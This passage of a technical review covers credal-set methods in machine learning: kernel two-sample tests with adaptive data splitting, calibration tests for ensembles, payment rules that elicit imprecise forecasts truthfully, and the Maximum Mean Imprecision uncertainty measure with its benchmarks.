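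Chau and colleagues extend the MMD to sets with the kernel credal discrepancy. For plausibility, this is the distance between the closest members of the two sets. The closest members of [0.7, 0.9] and [0.2, 0.6] are 0.7 and 0.6, which gives a squared MMD of 0.02. For [0.5, 0.9] the value is zero because the intervals overlap. For inclusion, the discrepancy is the distance from the second set to the farthest member of the first. For [0.5, 0.9] that member is 0.9, which is 0.3 away from the nearest probability in [0.2, 0.6], so the squared MMD is 0.18. The farthest member is always at a corner of the first set, so one only needs to check the individual hospitals, not all their mixtures.

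### The procedure

Suppose the scientist wants to test whether one German hospital's distribution belongs to the other country's credal set. The specification test has four steps.

1. Split every hospital's data into an estimation part and a test part.
2. Using the estimation parts, find the weights for the other country's hospitals that bring their mixture as close as possible to the German hospital's distribution in MMD.
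3. Create a sample from this mixture. For each new observation, choose a hospital with a probability equal to its weight, and draw a patient from that hospital's test part.
4. Compare this sample with the German test part in a permutation test. Compute the MMD between them, shuffle the country labels many times, and recompute the MMD after each shuffle. Reject the null hypothesis if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

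The plausibility test follows the same steps but chooses weights for both countries and samples from both mixtures.

Shuffling works because, when both samples come from the same distribution, the original labelling is as likely as any shuffled one. As *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* notes, the permutation test therefore has exactly the chosen false-positive rate at any sample size. Chau and colleagues were the first to use permutations in two-sample tests with unknown parameters, which here are the weights. But the false-positive rate is guaranteed to be exact only if the weights are correct, and step 2 only estimates them.

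### Why the test part must be small

Suppose the German hospital's rate is 40% and the right mixture of the other hospitals would match it, but the estimated weights give 41%. A test with 1,000 patients on each side will seldom detect this error, because chance alone typically moves the difference by about two percentage points. With 100,000 patients on each side, the test will nearly always reject the null hypothesis, even though it is true.

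The test can mistake error in the estimated weights for a real difference, and collecting more data does not fix this if the split between estimation and testing stays fixed, for example at half and half. With nₑ observations for estimation, the error in the mixture shrinks in proportion to 1/√nₑ. With nₜ observations for testing, the smallest difference the test can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√nₜ. Under a fixed split, both shrink at the same rate, so the error does not become too small for the test to detect.

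Chau and colleagues therefore let the test part grow more slowly than the estimation part, which they call adaptive splitting. They prove that estimating the weights changes the test statistic, nₜ times the squared MMD, by an amount of order √(nₜ/nₑ). If nₜ/nₑ goes to zero, the statistic has the same limiting distribution as it would with the correct weights. When the null hypothesis is false, the statistic grows without limit, so the power approaches 100%.

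Their rule sets nₜ = nₑ^(1−β), and they recommend β = 1/4. With that value, 256 estimation points go with 64 test points, and 10,000 go with 1,000. A larger β gives more protection against false positives but leaves fewer points for the test. With β = 1/2, 10,000 estimation points would go with only 100 test points.

Under the recommended setting, the protection improves slowly as the number of estimation points grows. The ratio √(nₜ/nₑ) is 0.5 for 256 estimation points and 0.32 for 10,000, and it reaches 0.1 only at 100 million. The theorem is therefore of little use for judging the test's accuracy at ordinary sample sizes, which has to be measured in experiments. The rule also reduces the test's power. With 11,000 observations, it leaves 1,000 for testing, compared with 5,500 under an even split, which makes the smallest detectable MMD about 2.3 times as large.

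### Several hospitals and two sets of weights

Testing inclusion requires a separate specification test for each hospital in the first country. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time. Chau and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. Equality has to be tested in both directions, so three hospitals in each country require six tests, each at the 0.83% level. A permutation test needs at least 119 shuffles to reach a p-value that low. Each additional hospital makes the correction stricter and a real difference harder to detect.

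Plausibility needs only one test, but the search covers both countries' weights at once. Chau and colleagues treat this search as a non-convex problem, in which an algorithm can stop before it finds the closest pair of mixtures. The sets would then appear farther apart than they are, and the test could reject a true null hypothesis.

The difficulty may be avoidable. The squared MMD is convex in both countries' weights together, because it is the squared length of a vector that depends linearly on all the weights. An estimate that is itself a squared length is also convex, but the common unbiased estimate may not be, because it can fall below zero.

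### Assumptions

The theory assumes a finite number of hospitals and independent observations within each one. It also requires a matrix of similarities between the hospitals' distributions to be invertible, so that only one set of weights gives the closest mixture. This condition fails when one hospital's distribution is a mixture of the others. For example, if three hospitals have rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, a rate of 40% can come from the second hospital alone or from equal shares of the other two.

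For the plausibility test, the invertibility condition seems impossible to meet when the null hypothesis is true. If the two sets share a distribution, some mixture of the first country's hospitals equals some mixture of the second's, which makes the matrix singular. The proof as stated would then not cover this test.

The result can probably be saved, because the test requires the two estimated mixtures to be close but does not require unique weights. If the sets overlap, the pair of mixtures closest on the estimation data has a true distance of order 1/√nₑ, whichever weights the algorithm finds. Adaptive splitting would make this error negligible in the limit, as it does for specification.

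### Experiments

In their simulations, Chau and colleagues compared three ten-dimensional Gaussian distributions with Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails. They repeated the tests 500 times at the 5% level, so an estimate of a true 5% rejection rate has a standard error of about one percentage point.

At 3,000 observations, tests with a fixed split had false-positive rates of 9% and 14%, compared with 4% for adaptive splitting with β = 1/3. The fixed-split rates are far too high to be chance, while the adaptive rate is consistent with a valid test. Chau and colleagues also report a significant improvement over the MMDQ methods, which are earlier tests for problems with estimated parameters.

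They then ran semi-synthetic experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The images are real, but the researchers built the distributions from them and so knew which null hypotheses were true. Adaptive splitting again gave valid tests.

Chau and colleagues did not apply their tests to real scientific data, and the insulin study is only an illustration. Experiments with known answers are the right way to measure false positives, but they don't show how useful the tests are in practice. In a real study, the hospitals within each country might differ so much that the two sets almost always overlap. The plausibility test would then rarely reject, however large the samples.

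### When each input has only one label

The poster lists checking the calibration of classifiers that predict credal sets among the possible uses of the specification test. For example, such a classifier could give each patient a range of probabilities for a disease. The range is valid if it contains the true probability of the disease for patients with exactly the same characteristics.

Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, object that the specification test needs data that rarely exist. It requires many observations from the same distribution. In supervised learning, this means many labels for the same input, but a typical data set has only one label per input. Two patients with different scans have different conditional distributions, so their labels are not a sample from the same distribution.

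They test calibration instead. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the patients given a 70% risk have the disease. They can therefore group patients who have the same prediction but different scans. The null hypothesis is that some weighted combination of the models in an ensemble is calibrated, where the weights may depend on the input. An earlier test by Mortier and colleagues used the same weights for every input.

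Jürgens and colleagues train a neural network on separate data to choose the weights, minimising prediction error plus a small penalty for poor calibration. They then measure the calibration error of the combined predictions on test data. To find out how large this error would be by chance, they draw new labels from the predicted probabilities 100 times and recompute the error each time. They reject the null hypothesis if the error on the real labels exceeds 95% of the recomputed errors.

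If no combination is calibrated, the credal sets cannot contain the true distribution for every input. But a calibrated combination can exist even when the sets do not contain the true distribution. Suppose half of all patients have a 10% risk, the other half have a 90% risk, and every model in the ensemble predicts 50% for everyone. The prediction is perfectly calibrated, yet the credal set contains neither true risk. An ensemble whose sets include every possible distribution would also have a calibrated combination, although its predictions are useless.

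In simulations with 400 test points, the false-positive rate was close to the chosen level but sometimes slightly above it, whereas the earlier test rejected far too rarely. Jürgens and colleagues attribute the excess to errors in the learned weights, the same problem that adaptive splitting addresses. They used equal amounts of data to learn the weights and to run the test. Their proof that the false-positive rate approaches the chosen level assumes that both amounts grow without limit, but it does not restrict their ratio. By Chau and colleagues' reasoning, the test could keep detecting the error in the weights if the test set grows too fast.

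Jürgens and colleagues also tested six ensembles on each of two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. They measured calibration error by squared differences and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities through their logarithms. On CIFAR-10, the tests rejected the same two ensembles with either measure. On CIFAR-100, they rejected all six with squared differences but only one with the divergence. For one ensemble with an accuracy of about 26%, the p-value was 0.000 with squared differences and 1.000 with the divergence, so a practitioner's conclusion could depend on the choice of measure.

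In all 24 comparisons on these photographs, a plain average of the models led to the same decision as the learned combination, whose weights vary with the input. The varying weights did help in the simulations, where testing the plain average rejected true null hypotheses far too often.

*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), by Alireza Javanmardi and colleagues, presents a method that faces the same shortage of data. The method turns credal sets into sets of labels that should contain the correct label with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds for each input if the credal sets are valid. If they may not be, the method needs calibration data with the true distribution of labels for each input. When many people label the same image, the share who choose each class can approximate that distribution. The specification test could then also be applied to one image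 at a time.

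## How can uncertain forecasts be reported honestly and measured?

A credal set can also come from an expert, who may be paid more if she reports something other than what she believes. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) look for a payment rule under which a forecaster does best by reporting her range honestly.

### Paying for one probability

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability q of rain and receives 1 − (o − q)² euros, where o is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. If she believes the probability is p, her expected payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero only when q equals p, so she maximizes her expected payment only by reporting what she believes. A payment rule with this property is called strictly proper. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she expects 0.79 euros for reporting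 0.7 and 0.78 for reporting 0.6 or 0.8.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. If the payment is 1 − |o − q| euros, for example, the same forecaster expects 0.58 euros for reporting 0.7 but 0.70 euros for claiming that rain is certain.

### Why the same idea fails for sets

Now suppose she believes only that the probability lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Singh and colleagues first apply the partial preference that usually comes with credal sets. By this preference, an honest report must earn at least as much as any other report under every distribution in her set, and more under at least one.

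No payment rule makes misreporting lower every forecaster's expected payment. Let P be a credal set and p one of its members. A forecaster who believes P must not gain by reporting p alone, so the expected payment under p must be at least as high for reporting P as for reporting p. A forecaster who believes exactly p must not gain by reporting P, so the reverse must also hold. The two expected payments are therefore equal, and the second forecaster loses nothing by reporting P.

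Singh and colleagues also conclude that a proper rule, under which honesty may tie with other reports, has to pay the same for every report. One small exception is a rule that pays everyone 1 euro but gives nothing to a forecaster who called rain certain on a day that stayed dry. Honesty is still never worse than lying under this rule, but reporting a 0.7 chance of rain earns the same as reporting a range of 0.6 to 0.8.

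Earlier work had reached similar conclusions. According to Singh and colleagues, Seidenfeld and co-authors proved in 2012 that a scoring rule for sets must either weaken the incentive to report honestly or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler warned in 2015 that such compromises can reward false precision.

### Drawing the rule after the report

The forecaster's credal set leaves many of her possible reports incomparable, so she cannot rank them all. Singh and colleagues bring in the decision-maker who will use the forecast, and who plays a role much like the operator's in imprecise learning. The decision-maker announces an aggregation rule, takes the best action under that rule and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the resulting utility. The forecaster uses the same rule to value her payment.

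Suppose the decision-maker chooses a number a between 0 and 1 and obtains a utility of 1 − (o − a)², where o is the outcome. If the rule is to average the two ends of the reported range, a report of 0.6 to 0.8 leads to a = 0.7. If that range is the forecaster's honest view, no other report earns a higher reward, but reporting 0.7 alone or 0.5 to 0.9 leads to the same action and so the same reward. Under the worst-case rule the action is 0.6, and every range that starts at 0.6 earns the same reward. Singh and colleagues argue that such ties remain for any single announced rule that respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one action above another whenever the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

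Their remedy is to announce only a distribution over rules and to draw one after the report. In the simplest case, each rule mixes the two ends of the range with a weight λ on the upper end, and the decision-maker draws λ uniformly between 0 and 1. If the forecaster reports a range from q₁ to q₂, the action is (1 − λ)q₁ + λq₂. She applies the same λ to her own belief and so values the payment at a probability of 0.6 + 0.2λ. Let d₁ = q₁ − 0.6 and d₂ = q₂ − 0.8 be her misstatements of the two ends. On average over λ, they cost her

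(d₁² + d₁d₂ + d₂²)/3,

which is zero only when both are zero. The honest range is now the only best report.

The incentive to report honestly is weak, however. An honest report earns an expected 0.7933 euros, while reporting the single number 0.7 earns 0.7900. In general, replacing a range of width w with its midpoint lowers the expected payment by w²/12 euros. For a yes-or-no event, a coin toss between the two ends would also work, and it would triple this loss.

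### What the remedy assumes

The result depends on the forecaster weighing her own belief by whichever rule the decision-maker draws. If she instead judges every draw by the middle of her range, her best report is 0.7. If she considers her worst expected payment over the whole lottery, her best report is 0.6. Both reports hide her uncertainty, so the payment does not ensure honest reporting in these cases.

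The lottery avoids the impossibility theorem only because each draw changes both the payment and how the forecaster values it, since she uses the member of her set that goes with that draw. Randomizing the payment alone would not be enough. If the decision-maker paid the average over all possible draws instead of drawing one, the payment would depend only on the report and the weather, so the theorem would apply. A decision-maker can ask the forecaster to change which member she uses, but cannot enforce this with money.

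The remedy also works only if different beliefs lead to different best actions. A finite list of actions cannot ensure this, because there are infinitely many beliefs. For example, a decision-maker who carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not will carry one under every λ, whether the range is 0.6 to 0.8 or 0.55 to 0.95. Singh and colleagues assume a finite list in their general framework, but their simulation allows any number from 0 to 1 as an action. In that simulation, a forecaster with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 did best under the random rule by reporting exactly that range, while the averaging and worst-case rules produced ties.

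With three or more outcomes, a credal set can have any number of corners, and the construction does not specify how to apply weights for a set with three corners to a report with five. One possible fix is to draw a random bet and use the member of the set that gives it the lowest expected value. This works for any number of corners, and the results for all possible bets together determine a closed convex set.

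Singh and colleagues consider Fröhlich and Williamson's 2024 work the closest to their own. Fröhlich and Williamson use only the worst-case rule, and their score is proper but not strictly proper. They also show that scoring well and being calibrated, which go together for single probabilities, need not go together for sets. A cautious decision-maker may prefer their approach because it uses the rule that will guide the decision. The random rule reveals the whole range, but the decision-maker has to act on whichever mixture is drawn.

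### From probabilities to capacities

A user given a credal set may want a single number for how uncertain it is. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (NeurIPS 2025), Chau, Caprio and Muandet derive one from a general distance between imprecise models.

The distance compares capacities. A capacity assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one. If one event includes another, its number is at least as large. Unlike probabilities, the numbers for two events that cannot both happen need not add up to the number for the event that one of them happens. Lower and upper probabilities are capacities.

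The Choquet integral extends expected value to capacities by adding up a payoff in layers. Suppose a bet pays nothing on a dry day, 40 euros in light rain and 100 in heavy rain. The bet pays the first 40 euros in any rain and the other 60 only in heavy rain. If the lower probabilities are 0.6 for any rain and 0.1 for heavy rain, the integral is 40 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.1 = 30 euros. With upper probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, it is 50 euros. The integral with lower probabilities never exceeds the lowest expected value in the credal set, and the two are equal if the lower probability is 2-monotone. This means that lower(A or B) + lower(A and B) is at least lower(A) + lower(B) for all events A and B.

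An integral imprecise probability metric is the largest difference between the Choquet integrals of two capacities over a chosen class of functions. For ordinary distributions the integrals are expected values, and one choice of class gives the MMD. Another class, the functions that equal 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the numbers that two models assign to the same event.

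Chau and colleagues prove that two capacities are identical if their integrals agree for every bounded continuous function. González-García, Chau and colleagues point out in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) that the credal sets behind identical capacities can still differ, because different sets can have the same lower and upper probabilities. The metric cannot separate such sets.

### Maximum Mean Imprecision

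Chau and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the distance between a model's upper and lower probabilities, and call this distance Maximum Mean Imprecision (MMI). In its total variation version, MMI is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. If the probability of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8, the MMI is 0.2, and for a single distribution it is zero. If someone trusts a distribution but allows that a fraction ε of cases may follow any other, the MMI is ε.

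They check it against six axioms from the literature:

1. The measure is non-negative and bounded.
2. It changes continuously with the model.
3. It does not fall when all the lower probabilities fall.
4. It is zero for a single distribution.
5. The uncertainty about two quantities together is at most the sum of their separate uncertainties.
6. It equals that sum when the quantities are independent.

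MMI satisfies the first four axioms in general. The last two need a 2-monotone lower probability and a class of functions that are each the sum of a function of one quantity and a function of the other. The total variation version does not use that class and fails the sixth axiom. Its value can never exceed 1, so two independent events about which nothing is known have an MMI of 1 each and also 1 together. This matters little in classification, where there is usually only one label to predict.

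The entropy difference, a popular alternative to MMI, is the highest entropy in the credal set minus the lowest, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Chau and colleagues say that it violates the third axiom, but their example shows only that it can stay the same when the set grows, which is a serious weakness but which the axiom as stated allows. For example, the ranges 0 to 0.5 and 0 to 1 for the probability of rain both have an entropy difference of one bit, while their MMI is 0.5 and 1.

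### Computing it

Checking every event is slow because K classes have 2ᴷ subsets, so Chau and colleagues give an upper bound that needs only one pass through the classes. The bound is 1 minus the sum of the classes' lower probabilities, and it can be loose. Suppose three predictors give a patient's three possible diagnoses the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). Each diagnosis has a probability between 0 and 0.5, and each pair has one between 0.5 and 1, so the MMI is 0.5. But all three lower probabilities are zero, so the bound is 1, the value for total ignorance.

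When the credal set comes from a finite number of predictors, there is an exact shortcut. The upper probability of an event A is the largest Pᵢ(A) and the lower probability is the smallest Pⱼ(A). The order of two maximisations does not matter, so

max over A of [maxᵢ Pᵢ(A) − minⱼ Pⱼ(A)] = max over i and j of [max over A of (Pᵢ(A) − Pⱼ(A))].

The inner maximum on the right is the total variation distance between two predictors, which is half the sum of their absolute differences over the classes. The MMI is therefore the largest such distance between any two predictors, which follows directly from the work of González-García and colleagues. In the example, every pair is 0.5 apart. Ten predictors form 45 pairs, so with 100 classes the calculation takes only 4,500 subtractions.

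Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, use the simplest case, with two predictors. They train a classifier on sets of plausible labels, such as the set of all distributions that give "cat" a probability of at least 70%. One output is trained to minimise the worst-case loss over each set, and the other to minimise the best-case loss. The MMI is the distance between the two outputs.

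### Does it find the errors?

Nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers test measures of it indirectly. In selective classification, a model makes no prediction for the inputs with the highest measured uncertainty, and its accuracy on the rest should rise if the measure is good.

Chau and colleagues trained ten random forests on each of two tabular datasets from the UCI repository, one on obesity and one on handwritten digits, and took ten pretrained neural networks for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They averaged the ten predictions to get the answer. MMI and its upper bound consistently beat the entropy difference and did almost exactly as well as the generalised Hartley measure. This older measure weights the subsets of classes by the logarithm of their size, so computing it also requires going through every subset. For CIFAR-100, Chau and colleagues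 treated the exact MMI as intractable and relied on the bound, although the pairwise calculation would have been easy with ten predictors.

Computing MMI requires the predicted probabilities. The MMD can be estimated from samples, but Chau and colleagues have no general way to do this for their metrics, because there is no standard way to draw a sample from an imprecise model. They derive an estimator only for the case where a known fraction of the data may follow any distribution. A hospital with patient records but no predictive model would still need the credal two-sample tests.

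González-García and colleagues, including Muandet, extend the approach to aleatoric and total uncertainty. Their epistemic measure is half the largest distance between two members of the set, so it is half the MMI in the total variation case. The aleatoric uncertainty of one distribution is its distance from the nearest certain prediction, so a credal set has a range of aleatoric values. Each certain prediction has a largest distance to a member of the set, and total uncertainty is the smallest of these largest distances. If the probability of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8, the epistemic value is 0.1, the aleatoric values range from 0.2 to 0.4, and the total is 0.4.

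They ran selective classification on 64 data sets from the KEEL repository. The table gives the average area under the curve that plots accuracy against the share of refused inputs, for the 59 data sets with at most ten classes.

| Uncertainty used to refuse inputs | Entropy measures | Hartley measures | Distance measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 79.5 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| Aleatoric | 89.2 | 83.8 | 89.2 |
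| Total | 88.4 | – | 88.6 |

In selective classification, the distance-based epistemic measure performed nearly as well as Hartley's and took 0.004 seconds per data set instead of 8.7. But refusing to classify inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty worked better than using either measure. Selective classification is a poor test of whether a measure has isolated epistemic uncertainty, because a model also makes errors when all its predictors agree but the outcome is random.

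### Sets against distributions

*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, including Chau, 2026) compares credal sets with the main alternative, a distribution over distributions. Earlier comparisons used different models for each, so a better score could simply reflect a better model. This paper instead represents the same four to ten predictions from one model in both ways. The distribution over distributions gives every prediction equal weight. The credal set contains all distributions that keep each class between its lowest and highest predicted probability, and it can be larger than the convex hull of the predictions.

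They applied three measures to each representation, training six kinds of neural network ten times each. Besides selective classification, they tested whether uncertainty was higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. The table shows some of the average scores. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 in the last two columns is chance.

| Measure | Representation | Selective classification, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | Familiar against unfamiliar ships |
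|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | distribution | 0.9823 | 0.8174 | 0.8822 |
| Label-wise variance | distribution | 0.9815 | 0.7694 | 0.8655 |
| Mutual information | distribution | 0.9807 | 0.7657 | 0.8694 |
| Generalised Hartley | set | 0.9822 | 0.8303 | 0.8856 |
| MMI | set | 0.9819 | 0.8038 | 0.8768 |
| Entropy difference | set | 0.9764 | 0.7797 | 0.8516 |

Neither representation was best in every test. The Wasserstein measure, which adds up the distances of the predictions from a central one, was best or tied for best in selective classification, where the differences were tiny. The Hartley measure was best in all four main tests with unfamiliar images. In each of those four, the gap between the best and worst measures for the same representation was more than twice the gap between the best set measure and the best distribution measure. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers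 should always name the measure, the model and the data when they make claims about a representation. They count eight benchmarks in the conference version and fourteen in the preprint, which reports that further experiments, with models trained on house numbers or clothing, support the same findings.

The Wasserstein measure had a higher average than MMI in seven of the eight main tests and tied with it in the other. One likely reason is that MMI, as computed in this comparison, depends only on the highest and lowest predicted probability of each class, not on how many predictions are near each. Suppose nine predictors put the probability of a disease at 0.7 and a tenth puts it at 0.1. The MMI is 0.6, the same as if five predictors gave 0.7 and five gave 0.1. The average distance from the median is 0.06 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. González-García and colleagues acknowledge this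 sensitivity to a single badly calibrated predictor. Ignoring how many predictors give each probability makes sense if there is no basis for weighting them, as with the hospitals. But if the predictors are networks that differ only in their random starting values, there is little reason to treat one outlying prediction the same as five.
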